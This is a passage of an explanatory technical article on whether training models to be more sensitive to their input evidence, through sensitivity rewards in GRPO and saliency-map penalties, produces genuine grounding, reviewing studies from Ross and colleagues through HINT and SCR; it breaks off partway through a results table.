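# Can training a model to increase its own input sensitivity produce genuine grounding?

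## What is input sensitivity, and when does it amount to grounding?

Input sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when part of its input changes or is removed. The idea applies to any model, but most recent work concerns vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and language models that answer questions from documents. Users want these models to answer from the evidence, which is the part of the input that settles the question, such as a shadow on an X-ray or a clause in a contract. A model is grounded when it answers because of the content of the evidence, so that its answer changes correctly when the evidence does.

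Several training methods try to produce grounding by increasing sensitivity. They measure how strongly the model reacts to its evidence and reward stronger reactions, in the hope that a model that depends on an image will also have learned to interpret it.

### Right answers without the evidence

These methods respond to the old problem that a model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces the finding to 2017, when Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on a popular set of questions about images could answer correctly from the question text alone. Most questions have a likely answer even without the image. The language prior is the answer a model would give from the question and its general knowledge, without any evidence.

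Stronger models have stronger priors. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (*Watch Before You Answer*, 2026) gave leading models only the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 58% to 63% correctly, where random guessing would score 10% to 25%. The questions allow ordinary shortcuts. The word "decorated" is enough to show that a decorated cookie becomes more colorful. General knowledge suggests that a person climbing down a cliff relies on a rope. If the options for where someone is pouring cooking oil are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok, the wok is the only plausible one. A model that guesses from typical cat videos will often be right that the cat is grooming itself.

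*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading models of the time kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and frontier models readily described images they had not been given. *Mirage* also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On the held-out test, this model beat every frontier model in the comparison and outperformed the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

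The 70% to 80% figure should be discounted somewhat because it is a ratio of raw accuracies, which include lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. More importantly, success without the image shows that the model didn't need it, but the model may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison of a model's answers with and without the image as a proxy because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the image contributed to it.

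Cases where the evidence contradicts the prior are more informative. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested eleven open models on images that contradict what a model would expect to see, and the models often answered from the prior. They relied on the image less when it was blurred, whether the prior was weak or strong. Models also answer from the prior when the evidence is text. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a value, such as a date, throughout the passages a model had retrieved, then asked the question again. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear outcome kept the original value, even though it no longer appeared in the passages. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still had a citation.

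### Four ways to measure sensitivity

Here x is the whole input, y is an answer, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y given x. Four measures of input sensitivity are in common use.

**The gradient.** This is the slope of the output with respect to each element of the input:

∇ₓ log p(y | x)

The gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the input has one entry for every pixel, or for every component of the word vectors. A large entry means that a tiny change at that point would shift the log-probability a good deal. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes the gradient as an approximation of influence, which it defines by the effect of removing the input. The approximation can fail badly. Suppose z is 1 when the evidence is present and 0 when it is absent, and the model gives the right answer with probability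 1 / (1 + e^(−10z)). With the evidence present, that probability is 0.99995, and the slope of its logarithm is only about 0.0005 because the curve has flattened out. Yet removing the evidence cuts the probability to one half.

**The drop in log-probability.** Here the experimenter actually removes a region R, a step called ablation, and compares:

s(R) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without R)

Suppose a contract states that payment is due on 30 June, and a model is asked for the due date. The model gives "30 June" a probability of 0.8 with the contract in its input and 0.2 without it. Removing the contract therefore lowers the answer's log-probability by ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This measurement takes one extra run of the model for each part of the input removed.

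**The KL divergence.** The drop concerns a single answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distribution of answers with the evidence, P, to the whole distribution without it, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all answers y

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The logarithm inside the sum is the drop for answer y, and P(y) is how often the model gives that answer when it has the evidence. So the KL divergence is the average drop over the model's own answers. In the contract example, suppose the only other answer is "31 December", with probability 0.2 when the model has the contract and 0.8 when it does not. Its drop is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. The average is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39, or 0.83 nats.

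Nobody can compute the full sum for long answers, because there are too many possible word sequences. Researchers instead sample answers from the model and average over the samples, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes.

**The share of attention.** In a transformer, the standard design for language models, many units called attention heads each spread a weight over the preceding tokens (words or pieces of words, and patches of an image) as the model produces the next one. The share that goes to a source s, averaged over the tokens of the answer, is:

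a(s) = (1 / |Y|) · Σⱼ Σᵢ αᵢⱼ, with i running over the tokens of s and j over the |Y| tokens of the answer

where αᵢⱼ is the weight on source token i during the production of answer token j. Attention comes free with every answer, but it records where a head drew information from, and later layers may make nothing of it. Heads also differ greatly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show a small model answering a question about the shortest field goal in a football report. One head put its weight on the three distances that mattered, while two others put theirs on seemingly unrelated words. Earlier work had found attention accurate as a guide to some models and highly inaccurate for others. Their own remedy was to learn how far to trust each head by checking it against ablations, so removal served as the standard and attention as the cheap substitute.

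"Removal" covers several operations. *HumanVQA* (2026) withheld images from a set of models whose accuracy was 57% to 94% with them and 49% to 60% without. Models that accept text alone received no picture, and those that require an image received a uniform gray rectangle. Other researchers mask part of the image, or replace the internal representation of one region with an average of its neighbors. Each method gives a somewhat different number, and a model may react to the gray rectangle or the mask itself. A change in output that does not track the content of the evidence is spurious sensitivity, which can mislead in several ways.

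None of the four formulas has a term for the correct answer. If the model misread the contract and gave "30 July" a probability of 0.8 with the document and 0.2 without it, the drop would again be 1.39 nats.

A low score is ambiguous too. Since no probability exceeds 1, the drop for an answer can't exceed −log p(y | x without R). If the model gives the answer probability 0.9 without R, the drop is at most ln(1 / 0.9), or about 0.11 nats. Photographs of unsurprising things will therefore score low even if the model reads them perfectly.

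### Four conditions for grounding

A working definition of grounding needs four conditions:

1. The output depends on the input.
2. It depends on the part of the input that settles the question.
3. When someone alters that part, the output moves to the answer that the altered version supports.
4. The output stays put when someone changes anything irrelevant.

The contract example shows that a sensitivity score doesn't identify the rule a model follows. Four hypothetical models, each following a different rule, all give "30 June" a probability of 0.8 with the contract and 0.2 without it, so they all have the same drop in log-probability of 1.39 nats. Three small edits distinguish them.

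| Rule the model follows | Payment clause deleted | Clause now reads 30 September | Supplier's address changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the date in the payment clause | No confident answer | 30 September | 30 June |
| Give the date customary in the trade whenever there is a contract | 30 June | 30 June | 30 June |
| Give the customary date whenever there is a payment clause | No confident answer | 30 June | 30 June |
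| Report the date in the clause, but only for suppliers at a familiar address | No confident answer | 30 September | No confident answer |

Only the model in the top row is grounded. The second never uses the clause. The third's answer depends on the clause being present but not on its content, so a client who relied on it after the date had changed would pay three months early. The last reads the clause correctly, but whether it reports the clause depends on an irrelevant detail. A large drop when the contract is removed guarantees only that the output depends on the input.

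Some published measures are designed to test only input sensitivity. *Learning to Look* (2026) asks yes-or-no questions about objects, with and without the real picture, and reports the gap between the two rates of "yes". The gap is a fair test of whether a model detects that it has no picture. A model that answered yes whenever it had a picture and no whenever it didn't would get the largest possible gap, whatever the pictures showed.

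Testing whether a model depends on the right part of the input requires a more local test. *Evidence-RL* (2026) argues that disturbing the whole image is not enough, because the image contains background and distractions as well as evidence, and a model may be reacting to any of them. The paper calls an answer grounded when the model's support for it depends on visual evidence at a specific location. This definition is deliberately narrow, and the third model in the table would satisfy it.

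Testing whether a model's answer changes correctly requires altering the evidence rather than removing it. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) ran this test on a vision-language model that reasons in internal numerical states before it answers. The image edits changed the correct answer in 81% to 86% of the pairs, but the model changed its answer in only 6% to 13%.

Abbas and colleagues compared removing passages with altering them. They treated their altered-value test as the truth about whether a claim came from the passages or from memory, then measured how well removal-based scores could recover it. Removing passages one at a time reached 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Their explanation is that deleting a passage withdraws support from every candidate answer, whereas altering it forces a choice between two. Where other passages repeat the same fact,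 or the model remembers it, deleting a passage reduces support for the answer only slightly, whichever source the answer came from.

The rate at which a model follows altered evidence depends partly on how believable the alteration is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, a seven-billion-parameter model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. A well-informed model may also notice the alteration. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model they tested gave the altered value, stated the true one, and objected that the source looked wrong. This is surely better than repeating the altered value without comment, but a crude test could mark it as a failure. The working definition can accommodate this response if the question is what the document says. That condition matters more for an encyclopedia passage, which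 can be wrong about when the Olympics took place, than for a contract, which is the authority on its own due date.

Stability under irrelevant changes gets less attention, but multiple-choice tests show why it matters. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a counting test whose answer options had a fixed layout. A model that exploits layout will change its answer when someone reorders the options, even though the picture is the same.

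### Two other meanings of the word

In philosophy and cognitive science, grounding usually refers to how words get their meaning. The symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad set out in 1990, is how a symbol such as "cat" comes to be about cats and not just about other symbols. This is a separate question from whether a model or person uses the input. A model could read the due date off a contract every time while it remains unsettled whether the word "payment" means anything to it, and a person who knows what the words mean may still answer from habit without reading the contract.

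In work on documents, people often call a text grounded when its source entails it, meaning that if the source is true then so is the text. This holds or fails regardless of how the text was produced. Abbas and colleagues adopt a distinction between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the passage entails the claim, and faithful if the passage also causally influenced the claim. If a model remembers a fact and then finds a passage that agrees with it, its citation is correct but not faithful.

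Checking entailment therefore cannot establish grounding in the causal sense. Abbas and colleagues found that, on each of six models, a standard entailment checker did no better than chance at telling claims drawn from memory apart from claims drawn from the passages. They attribute this to the difference between entailment and causal grounding, but their test also exposed a weakness in the checker. They had edited the passages so that claims from memory contradicted them, and the checker missed the contradictions.

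Vision research has long used "visual grounding" to mean finding the region of an image that a phrase describes, as *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) explains. A model may draw a box around the right object when asked and still answer the next question from its prior rather than from the image.

### Rewards, policies and GRPO

Most of the recent attempts to train for sensitivity use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives scores for them, and shifts toward whatever scored well. The score is the reward. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule for choosing outputs: given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The method in widest use in this area is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the policy samples a group of answers, and each answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets an advantage:

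Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in four is right, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that GRPO is appealing because it uses the group average in place of the second model that earlier methods needed to predict how good an answer would be. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that second model is typically as large as the policy.

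GRPO has two further parts that keep training steady. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the probability of an answer, and a penalty on the KL divergence keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Training for sensitivity uses the same KL formula, but it is meant to increase the divergence between answers with and without the evidence.

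A reward for correctness doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. If one sampled answer follows from the image and another is a lucky guess from the prior, both get a reward of 1 and training reinforces them equally. This happens often. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of the questions in a common video training set from the text alone. One remedy is to discard such questions, which raised scores in their experiments by up to 6.2 points compared with training on the full set. The other is to add a term for input sensitivity to the training objective.

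That term can go in two places. A term in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is one that the optimizer differentiates: it works out how each parameter of the model affects the term and adjusts the parameters to shift it. Such a term is a penalty if training pushes it down and a bonus if training pushes it up. A term in the reward is a fixed number attached to a sampled answer. The optimizer does not look inside the number, and only makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shah and colleagues set out the relation for the KL penalty in GRPO, and the algebra holds for any score K(y) computed from the model's own probabilities. The gradient of its average has two parts:

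∇ E( K(y) ) = E( ∇K(y) ) + E( K(y) · ∇ log p(y | x) )

where E is the average over sampled answers and ∇ the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. Putting K in the loss keeps the first part, and putting it in the reward keeps the second. Neither alone is the true gradient, except in special cases. Shah and colleagues tried four combinations of estimator and placement on language models. The one with a correct gradient trained stably, and two of the other three became unstable or collapsed.

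For sensitivity, the choice between loss and reward also determines which behavior training changes. Suppose K, the drop in the log-probability of y when R is removed from x, is added to the loss as a bonus. The derivative of log p(y | x) averages to zero over the model's own samples, so on average the bonus only lowers p(y | x without R). Training then directly changes how the model behaves when the evidence is missing. Putting K in the reward instead favors the sampled answers that depend most on the evidence, which changes what the model says when it has the evidence.

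Both placements are in use. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the GRPO objective for the divergence between outputs with the full image and with a masked one, and the optimizer differentiates this term. *Evidence-RL* computes the drop for each sampled answer and includes it in the reward, together with correctness.

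## What did the first methods that trained models on their own saliency maps achieve?

A saliency map, also called an attribution, gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much it contributed to the output. Researchers first used these maps to inspect finished models, and often found that a model relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it. In 2017, three researchers at Harvard added the map to the training objective to penalize reliance on known shortcuts. They were motivated in part by a model for pneumonia patients that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. Patients with asthma did have lower risk in the hospital's records, because they had received better care.

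### The penalty on input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient as their map. For one training example, their loss is:

L = −log p(y | x) + λ₁ Σᵢ ( Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ )² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last keeps the model's parameters θ small. The middle term is new. It uses a mask A, supplied by a person, which is 1 for every input element i (such as a pixel) that should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. For each marked element, the term sums the log-probabilities over all classes k, takes the slope of that sum with respect to the element, and squares it. Unmarked elements add nothing to this term, however steep their slopes.

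Because the penalty uses log-probabilities summed over the classes, it still acts on a confident model. In the earlier example of a saturated model, the slope of the right answer's log-probability was close to zero. The slope of the two answers' summed log-probabilities is 10(1 − 2p), where p is the probability of the right answer. This is about −10 for the saturated model, and it reaches zero, making the penalty vanish, only when the model is undecided (p = 0.5).

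The strength λ₁ is hard to choose because researchers normally tune such settings on held-out data, and held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the loss terms for wrong answers and wrong reasons are about equal. If λ₁ is much higher, the model does no better than guessing.

They tested the penalty on small networks and deliberately contaminated data. In Decoy MNIST, each image of a handwritten digit has a gray square in one corner. Its shade gives away the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. With the penalty on the squares, it scored 96% on the test, the same as on ordinary digits. Another dataset joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumors, so either set could predict the label. Without the penalty, accuracy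 was 92% with both sets present and 81% when the test data lacked the flower measurements. After training with a penalty on the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same whether or not they were present.

A third dataset, of five-by-five color images, could be classified equally well by checking whether the four corners matched or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. The network always learned the corner rule. Penalizing the corners made it switch to the other rule, but required masks for about 5% of the training images. When every training batch included some images with masks, 50 masks (0.2%) were enough.

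Ross and colleagues also devised a version for cases in which nobody has marked the shortcut. It works as follows:

1. Train a model without any mask.
2. In each training example, mark the input elements whose gradients are at least some fraction of the largest one (often 0.67).
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked elements.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the maps stop changing.

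The procedure produces a series of models that reach their answers in different ways. On the color images, the second model learned the top-row rule and the third learned nothing that worked. On Decoy MNIST, the second model recovered the normal accuracy, but some later ones relied on the gray squares again. The procedure does not identify the right model, so a person who knows the subject has to look at the maps and choose.

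### Suppressing a distractor and relying on evidence

Ross and colleagues considered both lowering a model's sensitivity to known distractors and raising its sensitivity to the evidence. They chose the first, shrinking gradients in irrelevant places. They gave two reasons for not enlarging gradients in relevant places: a good model's gradients should often be small when the input is far from borderline, and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be.

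The gray square is a distractor that should not influence the prediction on any image, so its gradient should be zero everywhere. To check this, one can randomize the square's shade and see whether accuracy holds. No single gradient value is right for the evidence, because the right sensitivity depends on the image. A clearly written 7 should stay a 7 when one pixel changes, whereas an ambiguous stroke may decide between a 1 and a 7. More sensitivity to the evidence is therefore not always better, and testing it properly requires altering the evidence and knowing which answer the altered version supports.

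Suppressing a shortcut can still increase reliance on evidence indirectly. The loss continues to penalize wrong answers, so a model that loses its shortcut must use something else to get them right. If the evidence is the only alternative, the model will learn to use it. In the color images, the model's largest gradients fell almost entirely on the corners or the top row, so as fewer fell on one, more fell on the other. Real data usually contain more than one shortcut, and a model penalized for using one may switch to another.

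A mask can also cover everything except the evidence. When Ross and colleagues penalized the network's sensitivity to every pixel outside the corners, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with nearly 10,000 without the penalty. This method still works by suppressing sensitivity, and it requires someone to know where all the evidence is. HINT and SCR, two methods for answering questions about images, instead tried to increase reliance on regions marked as relevant, but random cues were later found to work about as well as the correct ones.

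### Other maps and other penalties

The gradient describes tiny changes to single elements, and two research teams soon proposed richer maps. *Interpretations are useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used contextual decomposition, which splits the output of every layer into a part due to a chosen group of features and a part due to everything else, and carries the split through to the model's final scores. The group's share of the final score is β, and the penalty is λ · |β − target|, with a target of zero for a distractor. A group can be a single pixel or a whole patch, so the penalty can apply to single features or to combinations of them.

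Rieger and colleagues mainly tested their penalty on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images contained a colored patch, such as a band-aid, and none of the malignant ones did. On test images without patches, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.) This was barely better than simply leaving the patched images out of training, which gave 0.88. Ross's penalty reached only 0.75, but memory limits had forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate when training with it.

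Their other gains were larger, on data with planted shortcuts:

- **Colored digits.** Each digit had its own color in training, and the test set inverted the colors. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0% when the penalty fell on single pixels, which carry color but not shape. Gradient-based penalties did no better than the 10% expected from guessing.
- **Movie reviews.** The training reviews contained words that gave away whether the review was positive. Accuracy on unbiased reviews rose from 57% to 75% when the giveaway was an inserted word, and from 58% to 68% when it was "the" or "a". With "he" and "she" as the giveaway, accuracy on reviews containing those pronouns rose from 64% to 78%.

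Rieger and colleagues also tried to raise a feature's importance. Using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, they trained a model to give more weight to race and its interactions with other features. The share of Black defendants wrongly classed as high-risk fell from 47% to 39%, and the share of white defendants from 22% to 20%, while accuracy stayed about the same. This result is informative because the error rates are separate from the importance score that the training raised.

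Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, gave the whole approach its name. An attribution prior is a training penalty that pushes a model's saliency map toward a pattern chosen by people. They introduced a map called expected gradients, which scores input element i as:

φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) ]

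where f is the model's output, x′ is a random training example and α a random number between 0 and 1. In effect, the method walks from other examples to the present one and adds up the slopes on the way. This deals with saturation. In the saturated example, a walk from z = 0 (evidence absent) to z = 1 (evidence present) gives the evidence a score of ln 2, or 0.69, which is exactly the drop in log-probability when the evidence is removed. Averaging over the whole path would be slow, but Erion and colleagues found that one random x′ per example at each training step was enough.

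Their penalties do not say which features matter. They describe a general pattern that a sensible map should have:

| Pattern the penalty favors | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring pixels have similar scores | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | More than double the usual accuracy under heavy noise, but accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85% |
| Genes that work together have similar scores | Drug responses of 218 leukemia patients | Better predictions for new patients |
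| A few features carry most of the total score | Ten-year survival, with 100 patients for training | More accurate and sparser models over 200 repetitions |

The leukemia experiment had the best control. When Erion and colleagues replaced the real network of gene interactions with a random one, the gain disappeared, so the benefit came from the biological knowledge, not just from adding a penalty. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not help significantly either.

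They also had to stop models from satisfying the smoothness penalty by shrinking the whole map toward zero, which a model can do without changing its predictions. They prevented this by rescaling each map before applying the penalty. Other forms of this problem recur throughout the field.

The two groups disagreed about the methods' memory use and speed. Erion and colleagues reran the skin-lesion training and found that expected gradients and Ross's penalty used less memory than contextual decomposition when the whole network was trained. They attributed contextual decomposition's reported speed to freezing most of the network and doing much of the computation in advance. This is another reason to discount the poor score for Ross's penalty on skin lesions.

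### Where the approach works best

The case for these penalties is strongest when people know the shortcut and can separate it from the evidence. Decoy MNIST meets both conditions, and Rieger and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, reproduced the result there over thirty runs. The unpenalized model averaged 60.1% accuracy, and Ross's penalty raised that to 99.0%. Expected gradients reached 97.8% and contextual decomposition 97.2%. This result doesn't depend on trusting a saliency map, because the shades in the test images are random and a model that still followed them could not score 99%.

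*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) extended the idea to cases where people can name the distractor but have not drawn masks. It trains two classifiers side by side, one to recognize the object and the other to recognize the distractor, such as the background. It penalizes the object classifier when its saliency map overlaps with the distractor classifier's map. The method was tested on Waterbirds, which pairs types of bird with misleading backgrounds, and scored by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. The best of five variants scored 87.5%, against 86.0% for an established method that does not use maps. Ordinary training scored 23.7%, but it lacked the balanced sampling that both of the others used, so only a small part of that gap can be attributed to the maps. On a harder set of synthetic dog pictures, eX2L scored 66.3% and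 the best competing method 55.4%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points for each.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports better results than earlier penalties on all its datasets, including some with noisy masks, but acknowledges that the method still depends on the user identifying the shortcut and on reasonably accurate masks.

Some shortcuts, such as a tint that a scanner adds to a whole image, have no specific location to mask. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a method for such cases, RR-ClArC. It looks for the direction in which the network's internal state moves when the shortcut is present, then penalizes the squared slope of the output along that direction. If the direction is wrong, the penalty may also suppress useful information.

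### Whether a better map means better behavior

Ross and colleagues had reasoned that if a map faithfully describes a model's behavior, correcting the map should correct the behavior. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They arranged the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one X-ray view, and reversed the arrangement in the test data. An ordinary model scored an AUC of 0.20, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because it had learned to rely on the view. A gradient penalty called GradMask produced the maps that overlapped most with the marked disease, raising the overlap from 0.10 to 0.17, but its AUC was only 0.49. The best AUC, 0.68, came from training the network to respond to the whole image as it did to a version with the background scrambled, although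 this method's maps overlapped with the disease slightly less than the ordinary model's did.

Ross's penalty did almost nothing here (0.21), and in a similar test with two hospitals it scored 0.57, below the ordinary model's 0.70. The view of an X-ray affects the lungs as well as the edges of the picture, so a mask around the disease can't remove every trace of the view. On the group's synthetic images, where the shortcut was a separate box in the corner, models with better maps had also been more accurate.

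Later methods moved away from gradients. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, divide an image into 50 regions and search for a small set S that supports the model's answer y, using the score:

F(S) = p(y | S alone) + 1 − p(y | x without S)

A high score means that the regions in S are enough for the answer and that the model does poorly without them. The search ranks up to ten regions. If the top region lies outside a human-drawn mask of the object, training adds that region's F to the loss. For each lower-ranked region outside the mask, it adds the increase in F that the region brought. Regions on the object add nothing to the loss. Chen and colleagues apply this penalty at every tenth training step, and only to images that the model already classifies correctly with confidence above 0.75.

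The method therefore still works by suppression, treating everything outside the object as a potential distractor. Its advantage over a gradient penalty is that it measures the effect of actually removing regions. But it computes F on images with regions blanked out, so it directly trains the model's behavior on those images, and behavior on whole images changes only if the effect carries over.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with Ross's penalty and with two controls that use the same masks only to remove or replace backgrounds during training. The table gives accuracy in percent for three standard image models, showing the better of the two controls in each case.

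| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | Ross's penalty | Better background control | Subset constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 53.6 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 73.1 |

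The new method beat ordinary training every time and averaged about one point more than each control. But the better control beat it in three of the six comparisons, and where the new method gained most, Ross's penalty gained nearly as much. The saliency maps also improved, with the top-ranked region falling on the object more often in all six cases. On Saliency-Bench, kinds of maps not used in training improved in five of the six cases.

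Chen and colleagues also trained an agent that taps buttons on a phone screen. Its success rate rose from 84.6% to 89.2%, but each method was run only once. The published percentages fit a test set of 65 tasks, so the improvement would be three tasks. Rewarding successful taps with GRPO gave a success rate of 87.7%, but the saliency map's agreement with the target button fell from 82% to 77%. In one failure of the new method, the map correctly highlighted the "follow" button, but the agent reported a status instead of tapping anything.

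Chen and colleagues concede that a map concentrated on the object does not itself show that the model relies less on the background, and they make no claim of causal grounding. They report accuracy on ordinary validation images, where a familiar background can still help the model, so measuring its reliance on the background would require changing the background.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a colored patch, a background matched to the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. At test time they made the shortcut random. Penalties on the saliency map increased the share of attribution falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies of the images with everything except the clothing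 blanked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This worked better for patches and backgrounds than for the tint, which also covers the clothing.

These gains are generous estimates, since Dembinsky and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by the model's accuracy on the randomized test. The small gains don't contradict the results on Decoy MNIST, because these penalties act on the share of attribution that falls outside the object, whereas Ross's acts on the absolute size of that attribution. The share can fall because the gradients on the object have grown, even if the background has as much influence as before.

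In Dembinsky and colleagues' case with the strongest patch shortcut, combining all their training terms improved accuracy, reduced reliance on the patch and moved the maps toward the clothing. Yet when they blanked out pixels in the order the maps ranked them, the rankings predicted the effect on the model's answers less well than before. They conclude that training had moved the maps toward the clothing further than it had moved the model's behavior.

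## Why did irrelevant and random cues work as well as the right ones?

Most penalties on saliency maps train a model to ignore parts of its input. In 2019, two groups working on questions about images instead used human labels of relevant regions, called cues, to train models to be more sensitive to those regions. Their methods, HINT and SCR, raised accuracy on a difficult benchmark by seven to ten points. A year later, another group replaced the cues with random numbers and got the same improvement.

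### A benchmark with shifted answers

The benchmark was VQA-CPv2, where CP stands for "changing priors". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* by re-sorting an existing dataset of questions about photographs. They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, such as all the "What color is the" questions whose answer is "white", and put each group entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. In an earlier version built the same way, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

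Both sets contain the same kind of photographs, so a model that answers from the image should cope with the change. Every existing model that Agrawal and colleagues tried did much worse on VQA-CPv2 than on the ordinary split. The winner of a 2016 competition fell from 59.7% to 36.3%, and a model that received only the question fell from 43.0% to 16.0%.

### How HINT and SCR use the cues

Both methods fine-tune UpDn, a standard model of the time. An object detector picks out regions of the image, usually 36, and describes each with a list of numbers called features. The model weighs the regions by their relevance to the question, then scores every answer in a fixed list.

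HINT's cues came from an experiment in which people saw a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it until they could answer a question. These attention maps covered about 6% of the data. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used them as follows:

1. Give each region a human importance, E_in / (E_in + E_out), where E_in is the average human attention inside the region and E_out the average outside it.
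2. Compute the region's importance to the model, α, by taking the gradient of the right answer's score with respect to the region's features and adding up its entries.
3. Find every pair of regions that the model and the person rank in opposite orders, and add the gap |α₁ − α₂| to the loss.
4. Keep the usual penalty for wrong answers in the loss as well.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights did not improve accuracy (39.4%). Selvaraju and colleagues attributed this to attention being a poor guide to what the model uses. When they masked regions one at a time, the effects on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the attention weights.

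Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model can be sensitive to the right region and still give the wrong answer. In their example, a man is eating a banana and the model answers "hot dog", which is a more common answer in training. Their method, SCR, starts from a small set of candidate regions. One part of its loss penalizes the model if the right answer is less sensitive to all of these candidates than to some region outside the set. The other part takes the candidate v* that most influences the right answer and adds:

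L = Σₐ w(a) · ( S(a, v*) − S(right answer, v*) )

where S is the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to the region's features, summed over the features. The outer sum runs over up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the right one, and w(a) is small for near-synonyms such as "cow" and "cattle". The loss therefore makes wrong answers less sensitive to v* relative to the right one.

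SCR reached 49.5% with cues taken from people's written explanations and 49.2% with the attention maps. It still reached 48.5% without human cues, using the objects named in the question or answer as candidates. Those candidate sets contained only 54% to 57% of the objects in the human ones. In retrospect, this was an early sign that cue quality mattered little.

### The same gain from random cues

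*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) reran both methods with four kinds of cue. The first was the human cues. The second, called "irrelevant" cues, replaced each human importance s with 1 − s, so the least relevant regions ranked highest. The third gave every region a random importance between 0 and 1, drawn once. The fourth drew new random numbers on every pass through the data, so the model had no consistent region to rely on.

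The table gives their accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs. The last column is for models trained and tested on VQAv2, the dataset VQA-CPv2 was made from. In VQAv2, answers have similar frequencies in the training and test sets.

| Method and cues | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
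| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
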